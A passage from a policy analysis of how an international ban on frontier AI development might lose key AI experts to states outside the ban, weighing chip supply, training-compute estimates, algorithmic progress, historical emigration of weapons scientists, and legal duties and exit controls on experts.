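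A strong industry also makes it harder to know how much the experts added. The United States would probably have built large missiles without von Braun, though perhaps later. Egypt could not have started a missile program without the Germans, but it got almost nothing from them. Each expert may save the most time for a state like the Soviet Union in 1945, which had almost everything it needed except the knowledge the Germans brought. A coalition should therefore worry most about experts emigrating to holdouts with large technical industries that are only a little behind.

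### Recruitment, denial or control by pay

In Paperclip, American officials aimed both to use the experts' knowledge, which they called exploitation, and to keep it from other states, which they called denial. Hagmann writes that denial became the main aim as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In 1949 officials listed Austrian scientists whose return to Austria they wanted to prevent "at all costs", including the physicists Lise Meitner and Erwin Schrödinger. Britain had a similar aim in 1945 when it interned leading German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, a house in England.

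The American effort to keep German scientists from working for the Soviet Union had poor results. In the CIA memo *German Scientists* (May 1950), an official called the early programme "almost a complete failure" and named a dozen specialists who had gone to the Soviet Union or its satellites. The Army had offered jobs, reopened laboratories and handed out extra rations, but immigration rules and the lack of a firm policy undermined these efforts. Schintlmeister, a physicist working for the Soviet Union, came to the American zone on a recruiting trip. The Americans had no firm job to offer him and considered kidnapping him, but let him go back.

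The official concluded that closing the borders of the zone would fail without firm offers, and that experts needed "a real scientific and economic inducement" to stay. This is useful testimony from someone close to the programme, but the official was arguing against new efforts at denial and so had a reason to stress past failures. The memo's examples also come mainly from nuclear research. Paperclip did keep von Braun and most of his senior colleagues from the Soviet Union, though Soviet engineers still copied their rocket within about three years. The government also did not give up on denial. A year later, the CIA's *Conversation with Mr. Park Armstrong, Department of State* (1951) recorded a discussion of a new denial programme, Project 63.

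Scher and colleagues cite Paperclip as a case in which a government controlled researchers by paying them well. Some evidence supports this. Hagmann reports that American salaries, much higher than West German ones, were a major attraction for later recruits. Of the first 16 at Fort Monmouth to become permanent residents, 11 still worked there some twenty years later. But many recruits arrived without valid visas and spent years in military custody, during which officers read their letters and wrote reports on their behaviour. Pay was therefore only one means of control, and it did not guarantee that people would stay in government work. Lehovec, for example, asked to leave the Army's laboratory because private companies paid more.

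A more serious problem with Paperclip as a precedent is that it paid weapons engineers to keep building weapons. Von Braun wanted to build rockets, and the Army paid him to do it. A coalition enforcing a development ban would have to pay AI experts to give up the work they most wanted to do. Egypt is a closer precedent, since West Germany and its companies apparently drew people out of Egypt's weapons programme by offering them other jobs. Even there, the new work could be quite close to the old. Gronau, for example, ran a section of West Germany's space research society after he came back from building fighters.

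### How much of the movement was voluntary

Most of these moves are weak evidence of how many experts would emigrate because of a ban. Soviet soldiers deported most of those who went to the Soviet Union. The US Army moved others out of the future Soviet zone in 1945, often on a day's notice, and put many of them in villages where there was no research to do. Those who did have a choice were deciding whether to leave a defeated country where food was scarce. The physicist Heinz Barwich said he went to the Soviet Union because he was unemployed and had three small children and a fourth on the way. Where people went also depended a good deal on chance. Manfred von Ardenne, later a celebrated scientist in East Germany, had offered his services to the Americans, but the Red Army reached Berlin first.

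An AI expert in a rich coalition country would have far better reasons to stay than German weapons scientists had after 1945, but would not normally need an army's permission to leave and could compare offers from several states. The German case gives no way to tell which of these differences would matter more. There is no count of how many specialists refused offers, though Hagmann notes that some did because they wanted to help rebuild German research.

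The Stuttgart group comes closest to experts leaving by choice. By 1959 the occupation was over and West Germany was prosperous. Pilz and Goercke were heads of department at an institute in their own field. They left because Egypt would let them build large rockets and West Germany would not give them enough to do. This supports the worry that some experts will move for the work itself even when they have a respectable job at home. But the group included only a few dozen people, and nobody has compared them with the German rocket engineers who stayed.

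## What a state outside the ban could do with AI experts

Like Egypt, a state outside the ban might hire capable experts but lack the industry they need, because the coalition would control almost every company that makes advanced AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team infers that such a state would pose few problems without chips, however many experts it hired. This conclusion is reasonable for a state with a few dozen chips but poor for one with ten thousand.

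### The coalition's hold on chips

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A holdout would have to replace all of these firms. China is trying to do this, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes its progress as slow.

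The coalition would therefore need Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States and China. If South Korea refused to join, the coalition would lose control of two of the three main memory suppliers, and South Korea would have memory to trade for finished chips.

Export controls do nothing about chips a holdout already has. MIRI's team expects these stocks to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but gives no rate. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, the holdout would still have 59 percent after five years, and training methods that became about 11 percent more efficient each year would make up for the loss. Obsolescence would matter less under a ban than it does now, because an old chip does as many operations per second as it did when it was new, and the coalition would no longer be using newer chips to train ever larger models.

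A state outside the ban could also add to its stock of chips by smuggling. Batches of a few thousand chips would be too small to matter to a leading AI company, but a handful of them would bring the state's stock to 10,000. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million, which many governments could afford.

### What a given number of chips can train

An H100 peaks at about 9.9×10^14 operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. Chips run slower than this in real training because they spend time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve, assumed to be 40 percent in the table. A run's length in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation.

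| Size of training run | 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for further training of existing models | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP, the level above which it prohibits training | 5 years | 3 days |
| 4×10^24 FLOP, about what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. They estimate that a cluster of 16 would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming a faster 8-bit format and 50 percent utilisation. Other reasonable assumptions can change such training times by a factor of two or three. Even so, an expert with 16 chips could not train a large model from scratch in any useful time, while one with 10,000 chips could pass the prohibited level in about three days.

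The coalition could hardly detect and stop a three-day run before it finished, so it would have to notice the chips arriving or the data centre being built. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and a site for 10,000 chips would be much smaller than most frontier data centres.

### How better training methods change the sums

These times are for today's methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score, C, and related it to the FLOP used in training, F:

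C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with computing, and b measures the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so b is the same for all of them and k can be estimated from the differences between them. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

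If that rate continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need less and less time on the same chips:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 500 years | 290 days |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 83 years | 49 days |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 14 years | 8 days |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 2.3 years | 1.4 days |
| 4 | 7.7×10^22 | 5 months | 5 hours |

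The compute needed to train such a model would fall below the draft's prohibited level in a little over two and a half years. After four years, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could train it in months. The limits on chips would then offer no protection unless the coalition kept lowering them.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, depending on which Llama family they used to estimate k. They also assumed that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check.

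Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest gains in efficiency depend on scale. They trained small language models using transformers, which developers use now, and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but for very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold.

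Even a small cluster is large enough to benefit from most of the methods Gundlach and colleagues examined, so a coalition can't count on a holdout with few chips gaining little from new methods. The very small runs were about 10^15 FLOP, which 16 H100s complete in under a second. For runs of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in 24 days, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 3,360-fold. Their extrapolation implies a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. After four years of progress at that rate, the 10^26 FLOP model would still take 16 chips about 26 years, but it would take 10,000 chips 15 days.

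A host whose chip stock cannot grow would also gain less from some new methods than companies' measurements suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that companies usually measure a new method on a larger training run than the last one, which overstates the gains from methods that work best at scale. In Davidson's invented example, a measured gain of about threefold falls to 2.5-fold when computing power stays fixed. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the correction small.

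### Who would make the progress

Both estimates describe a period when tens of thousands of researchers were improving methods with more computing every year. A holdout would have to continue with far fewer people and chips. Gundlach and colleagues add that limited computing makes good methods less useful and also harder to discover, because some look unremarkable until someone tries them in a large run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise treat spending on computing as a source of new methods, so that a slowdown in spending slows the discovery of methods, but their model assumes this link and they did not test it.

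Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. In this model, a host state with as many good researchers as a leading company but a hundredth of its experimental computing would progress at 0.01^0.45, or about an eighth, of the company's speed. If the company's methods improved sixfold a year, the host's would improve by about 25 percent. To match the company's speed with that computing, the host would need about 43 times as many researchers as the company.

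The actual fraction may be smaller than a hundredth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year, less than 0.5% of what Anthropic would spend in a year at that rate. Some of Anthropic's spending pays for serving customers, so the gap in experimental computing alone is probably smaller.

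The most useful thing an emigrant could bring to a host with few chips would therefore be what they already knew. A leading company has spent billions finding out which methods work in large runs, and a person who remembers the results can tell the host what it could never afford to find out itself. If methods had been improving sixfold a year and the host was two years behind, catching up completely would be worth as much as having 36 times as many chips. Few emigrants could pass on everything, and the host could learn much of it from published papers. The host would also gain this advantage only once, because the coalition would no longer be developing new methods for it to steal.

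Catching up seems to be much easier than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, between 2023 and 2025, the computing needed to match an earlier model's ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate may be too high, because it starts from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers seem to have used unusually large amounts of computing for the results they got. It also includes gains from copying others, which would stop once nobody was ahead.

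### Fewer chips than expected

The most recent evidence makes emigration look more dangerous. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. By the calculation above, a host with 10,000 H100-equivalents could carry out any of those training runs within 290 days if its staff knew how.

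Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If it does, an Anthropic engineer could teach a foreign project methods that it could not learn from most of the industry. McCandlish also said that computing remains an important foundation of AI research.

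In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's models but not all, and that Anthropic's strongest may have used more computing. Nesov guessed that one of them used 3×10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s almost two and a half years with the methods of the time, or about ten months with newer methods. A host state would still have to get its first attempt nearly right, because a failed run could waste most of a year.

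These findings affect which experts a host would want. A country with 5,000 chips would have little use for someone whose skill is keeping 100,000 working together. Someone who knows how to get more from each chip would be very valuable there, because the host could not buy enough chips to get the same result. Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts this kind of work most tightly, so a ban would take away the jobs of the people a chip-poor host most needed.

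### AI systems that do the research

A host state might not need many people if AI systems could do their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time on a test of reproducing research results in 2024, and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. It distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and supervising a training run, from research.

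METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably used more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive, which would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half.

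If AI labour caused most of the speed-up, a state outside the ban with good AI systems could do without most human researchers. If more computing caused much of it, copying Anthropic's use of AI would do less for a state with few chips. AI systems that do research also need chips, so such a state would have to divide its small stock between running those systems and running the experiments they propose.

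Automation has not removed the need for people so far. In July, METR (2026) calculated how much Anthropic's researchers gained overall from producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken up half of their working time, one standard economic model implies that their total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because people still had to do the rest of the job. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly says that overall progress speeds up less than engineering does, because engineering is only part of research labour and labour is only one input.

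For now, automation probably makes junior engineers easier to replace and a few experienced people more valuable, since each can direct more work. Twenty good emigrants with capable AI systems might do what two hundred would have done in 2024. That favours a small host state, which could recruit and hide twenty people more easily than two hundred. Experienced people would lose this added value if AI systems learned to choose good research directions themselves, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

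Anthropic's redactions to a published assessment suggest that its employees know things a rival could use. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described this as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of Anthropic's staff presumably know the same information.

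### What open-weight models already provide

A host state could start with existing models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model or train it further. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies through a ban or an export control. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. A state that downloaded them would get the result of training runs that the draft treaty would prohibit. Sixteen H100s are enough to run either one, though serving millions of users would take many more.

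Open weights replace some of what an expert could offer, because the host no longer needs anyone to build a capable model from scratch. But they also give an expert a model to improve. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, 12 points above GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Small gaps mean little because different models were tested with different settings, but a skilled team can evidently improve a model a great deal after pretraining.

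This later work varies in how much computing it needs, and a small host could do some of it. Further training of 10^23 FLOP would take an afternoon on 10,000 chips, or six months on 16. Experts in reinforcement learning might therefore be the most useful recruits for a state with few chips and a good open-weight model.

The later a ban begins, the less a holdout will depend on any particular emigrant, because it will have better AI models to work with. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models. A ban that began in 2028 would therefore leave holdouts with much better free models than one that began in 2026, including models better able to do AI research.

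### Where the chips are

Governments rarely publish how many AI chips are in their countries, so any ranking of possible hosts involves guesswork. The Gulf states are the clearest example of countries that might stay out of a ban and have many chips. If one H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the 50 megawatts that Saudi Arabia's Humain agreed to set aside for Cohere would power roughly 35,000 of them. They could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 84 days. The agreement is a plan, so the chips may not be in place, but it shows that the 10,000 chips in the example are a modest number for a rich state.

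The Gulf states' chips are also vulnerable, because they come from American companies and foreign firms own some of the data centres. A coalition could cut off maintenance and spare parts, and Amazon's long shutdown in the Emirates and Bahrain shows how easily an attack can put data centres out of use. The draft treaty would allow the coalition to escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware.

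Other states, such as India, Singapore and Switzerland, could attract researchers, but it is less clear how many chips their governments could turn to prohibited training. MIRI's team argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, and would join the ban under pressure. States already under heavy sanctions have less to lose by refusing, but would also find it harder to buy chips.

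The coalition's members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, so the state best able to use restricted experts could be a member that cheated or withdrew. The Soviet Union, for example, kept rebuilding the V-2 in its zone of Germany after the Allies had banned rocket research. The draft would give a departing member 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters. A large member that refused would already have chips and experts, so people from abroad would add comparatively little.

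## Legal duties and exit controls that follow the expert

A coalition that controlled most of the world's chips could still lose the experts who know how to do more with fewer chips. It could forbid them to help prohibited projects anywhere in the world, or forbid them to leave. The United States tried something close to the first approach with chip engineers in 2022, and China tried the second with technology specialists in 2026.

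### The do-not-assist duty

The duty not to assist in Article VIII(4) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues binds only states. Other clauses require each state to prevent such research "within its jurisdiction" and to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations". An American engineer who moved abroad to work for a noncompliant government might fall outside all of these provisions. The United States could read "jurisdiction" as covering its citizens everywhere, but the draft does not clearly require it to.

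The later post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the same paragraph as the basis for a duty that would still bind experts after they move abroad, with arrest for those who violate it. To impose that duty, the coalition would have to change the treaty's wording or rely on each member to pass its own law.

A law that follows experts abroad needs jurisdiction over them. States can regulate what their own citizens do abroad, but they have much less power over foreigners. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the US Commerce Department cannot assert a "foreign persons" rule to match its rule for Americans. The department instead controls certain foreign-made goods and exempts partner countries that adopt equivalent controls. A coalition would have less of a problem because each member could bind its own nationals. It would have the most difficulty with citizens of states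 outside the ban. If India stayed outside, for example, an Indian researcher could leave a laboratory in California and go home, and no coalition member could bind them as its national.

The coalition could try to close this gap by regulating the knowledge instead of the person. The United States already requires a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the country. Its Atomic Energy Act goes further and treats certain information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, including in private work. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on teaching or publishing AI methods would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

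Extradition would rarely help. Most extradition treaties cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, and the research would be legal in the host state. The coalition would usually have to wait until the expert travelled to a member state. The threat of arrest would therefore grow with the size of the coalition, because the expert could safely visit fewer countries.

The coalition would also have to find out what the expert was doing. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. An emigrant's new job might be easy to discover at a public company but very hard to discover at a secret laboratory.

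### The American rule on chip workers

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued controls on China's chip industry. One of them required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in Chinese plants. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and foreigners living in the United States, according to Semiconductor Digest. The law firm Covington (2022) explained that the requirement applied even when the work involved only foreign-made items that US export law did not otherwise cover. An American using Japanese equipment in a Chinese plant could therefore need a licence.

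The rule is a good test of a do-not-assist duty because it applied to people who already lived abroad. They had almost no time to prepare. Arnold & Porter (2022), another law firm, reported that the rule took effect in phases, on 7 and 12 October, and the restriction on people began on the later date.

Estimates of how many people the rule affected vary with who is included. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens among the top executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, Mezha.Media reported. Almost all had moved to China after years in Silicon Valley. Days after the rule appeared, Gordon (2022) forecast in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that it could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and perhaps force them to choose between their job and their citizenship.

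Some American workers left almost at once. Two large companies, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura, stood down American workers, according to media reports cited in South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. A senior YMTC engineer quoted by Fudzilla said that some of the Americans had been key to the company's breakthroughs in memory chips, but that their departure was unavoidable. An analysis in Semiconductor Digest described "mass withdrawals" from several companies but gave no numbers.

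There seems to be no public count of how many people left, stayed or changed citizenship. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported that the rule would probably affect fewer people than observers had first feared. It also mentioned reports of Chinese Americans leaving the industry or having to give up US citizenship to remain. Because the United States let some people continue working, the number who stayed in China would not show how many defied the rule.

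The best-documented company is AMEC, a Shanghai maker of machines that etch chips. The Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls* counted six US citizens among its senior executives and key researchers. Their later decisions differed:

- Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, both naturalised Americans, resigned from the board some months after the rule, according to Lilian Zhang of the South China Morning Post. They cited personal reasons, and a Chinese director resigned with them.
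- Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, also US citizens, left the company's list of core technical staff but remained employees, Shen reported. TMTPost's Zhang (2025) reported that three other US citizens had stepped back from core research roles in August 2023.
- Gerald Yin, the founder and chairman, gave up US citizenship and became a Chinese national again. According to Yicai Global, AMEC's annual report listed Yin as American for 2022, gave no nationality for 2023 and listed him as Chinese for 2024.

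Yin had worked in Silicon Valley for 20 years before founding AMEC in 2004. AMEC did not explain Yin's change of nationality in its annual report, so the link to the chip rule is an inference, though a plausible one. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reported that Yin, then 82, planned to sell some AMEC shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

It is harder to tell what changed for the employees who stepped back. They may have stopped doing restricted work, or they may have kept advising colleagues under a less conspicuous title. An outsider who sees a change in a list of core staff cannot tell which happened without knowing what those employees say in meetings.

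The rule seems to have reduced the help that Americans gave to Chinese chipmakers, at least in the first weeks. The first departures came too early for prosecutions to have caused them, so the threat of prosecution was apparently enough for many people and employers. But the chipmakers also had a commercial reason to comply, since they presumably hoped to buy again from the American suppliers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, which had suspended sales and services to them. An AI laboratory in a noncompliant state would have less to lose by keeping its American staff if the coalition had already cut it off from chips.

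AMEC also publishes the names of its core technical staff, and the Wall Street Journal used company filings and websites for its count. A secret AI project would publish no such information, so a do-not-assist duty would be harder to monitor than this rule was. Yin's case shows that enforcement can fail even when the work is public, if the person's career and company are in the other country. Most restricted experts would find it harder to do what Yin did, which was to regain a former nationality. A noncompliant state could make it easier by offering passports to recruits.

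### China's exit rules

China's rules restrict the expert's travel rather than the work. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation, which the government announced on 31 July 2026 and which took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows officials to stop Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds.

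| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
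| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No fixed term |

The third ground is the most likely to affect AI experts, but Article 4 does not name AI or any other field. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, emphasise that officials can ban someone only for a violation, not merely because of their occupation or employer. Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI engineer accused of leaking technology could easily fall under that exception and might not learn of the ban until they reach the airport.

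A violation may also be easy to commit. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They recommend particular care with staff in AI and chips, and with employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. Cautious employers may therefore restrict more travel than the regulation does.

Officials were already restricting AI experts before the regulation existed. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) said the news agency could not immediately verify it. This practice is broader than the written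 rule that Song and Guan describe because it covers people based on their importance.

The most prominent case involves Manus, an AI start-up whose two Chinese founders moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) reports that when Meta tried to buy the company for $2 billion, China blocked the deal and barred both founders from leaving the country. It also cites a report that some DeepSeek staff were asked to surrender their passports. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026) dates the blocking of the Manus deal to April, so the government was using older powers, and the case doesn't show how it will use Article 4.

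It is too early to measure the regulation's effect on hiring or returns. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) showed in July that scientists in various fields were still arriving. Both articles were published after the first reports of travel approvals but before the regulation, and many of the people in them must have decided to move earlier. The Carnegie data on AI researchers stop in 2025. So far, the evidence shows that China could tighten travel for its leading AI staff without an obvious collapse in returns, but it does not rule out a slower decline.

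### How controls can increase the loss

**People may leave before the rule takes effect.** China gave 46 days' notice of its regulation. Posts about 15 September filled social media in the weeks before that date, and one Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* had felt no panic until the posts appeared. The government's internet regulator then said the rules would not affect ordinary travellers, ABC News reported. Public alarm does not prove that people emigrated, however, and no figures show that AI experts left early.

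A simple calculation shows how large an early exodus would have to be to defeat the purpose. Let r be the number of experts who would leave each year with an open border, e the share of them that the control stops, and T the number of years it lasts. If A people leave early who would otherwise have stayed throughout, the control reduces the total loss only if:

A < e × r × T

Suppose that 100 of 5,000 experts would leave each year, and that an exit control stops nine in ten of them for three years, keeping 270 people at home. If fear of the closed border drives out more than 270 experts who would otherwise have stayed, or 5.4 percent of the 5,000, before the control takes effect, the coalition loses more people than it would without the control. The calculation also leaves out experts who would have left anyway but go sooner, which gives the host extra years of their work.

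A government can shorten the warning experts get before controls take effect. The American chip rule gave them five days at most, and AMEC denied that its US executives had known of it in advance. China required important AI staff to get approval for travel before the public had heard of the requirement. States negotiating a development ban in public could not keep the warning this short unless they imposed temporary controls when talks began, and those controls could themselves alarm people.

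A do-not-assist duty gives experts less reason to leave early than an exit ban does. An expert who leaves a week before an exit ban begins has escaped it, but would still be bound as a citizen by a do-not-assist duty that began after they left. They would gain from leaving early only if they also meant to change nationality or never come back.

**Experts who are already abroad may stay there.** Under the second ground in Article 4, an exit ban begins when the person returns to China, so someone who fears that officials will regard their foreign work as harmful can avoid the ban by not going home. The Manus case gives founders of other relocated companies a similar reason to be careful. About three in ten of the Chinese-origin researchers in the Carnegie sample worked outside China in 2025, so even a small drop in their willingness to return could keep more people abroad than officials stop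 at the border.

The do-not-assist duty could have the same effect on a coalition's own emigrants. An expert who spent six months at a prohibited laboratory and regretted it would face arrest on returning, and might decide it was safer to stay. The penalty would then help the host keep its staff. A coalition could reduce this risk by promising not to prosecute people who came back by a certain date, though some experts might then feel free to try the foreign job first.

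**Newcomers may avoid the field or the country.** In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicts that elite researchers and founders may still find ways to cross borders, but that students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs will move less. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis whom Prior quotes, thinks China's limits on skilled workers will harm it more than its limits on capital, partly because engineers may refuse overseas posts if they fear an indefinite ban. Both are forecasts given without data.

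Foreign researchers may also hesitate to move to China because they worry about being able to leave. The Straits Times reported that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants over the past two years. But the US State Department warned Americans in September to be more cautious in mainland China because of its exit bans.

China wants more people to develop advanced AI, but a coalition would want fewer, so it would welcome some of this deterrence. It would still need newcomers to do safety research and check other states' compliance. If students feared they would lose their freedom to travel by learning about AI, the coalition could run short of the experts it needed to enforce its ban. Students from noncompliant states might also stay at home, where they could do prohibited work without ever coming under a coalition's rules.

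### Delaying a few hundred people

Supporters of controls can answer that if only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models, as Scher and colleagues believe, a coalition could restrict those people and leave everyone else free to travel. Most students and mid-career engineers would then have little to fear. The control might also need to last only a few years, while the coalition moved chips into monitored buildings and persuaded more states to join, which would leave fewer possible employers outside the ban.

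The best argument for exit controls is that they could leave a foreign project with too few experts, and a simple example partly supports it. If 30 people on a list of 300 wanted to leave and a control stopped nine in ten of them, only three would get out, which is too few to staff much of a project. But the list would have to contain the right people, who would also have the most contacts and the best foreign offers. Some would guess that they were on the list and could leave before the control took effect. If 20 of the 30 left early, the control could stop only nine of the remaining ten, and the host state would get 21 experts.

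Delaying an expert's departure has limited value on its own, as the case of the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen showed. A three-year delay would help if the coalition used the time to remove the host state's chips or bring that state into the agreement. Otherwise the expert could arrive three years later with much the same advantage.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. It allows only restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. A short list of restricted experts, with individual reasons and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend under that test than a travel ban on all AI researchers.

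An exit control also does not stop experts from helping a foreign laboratory from home, so the coalition would need a legal duty not to assist such laboratories in any case. Exit controls are therefore easier to justify as a temporary addition for a few people whom the duty would probably not deter, such as those with a second nationality or no wish to return.

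## Whether grants kept Soviet weapons scientists at home

The largest test of redirection programmes began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when Western governments paid tens of thousands of its weapons scientists to do civilian research. Few of these scientists are known to have gone to work for hostile states. The grants may have helped, but it is hard to tell how many would have gone without them.

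### The fear of 1991 and 1992

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its several hundred institutes working on weapons of mass destruction employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Many then lost their work or much of their pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Scientists could now leave the country, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them.

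These scientists were poorer than restricted AI experts would be, so a foreign salary should have tempted them more. But their work was still legal. Many kept their posts at weapons institutes and could hope that the state would start paying them properly again, a hope AI experts would not have under a development ban.

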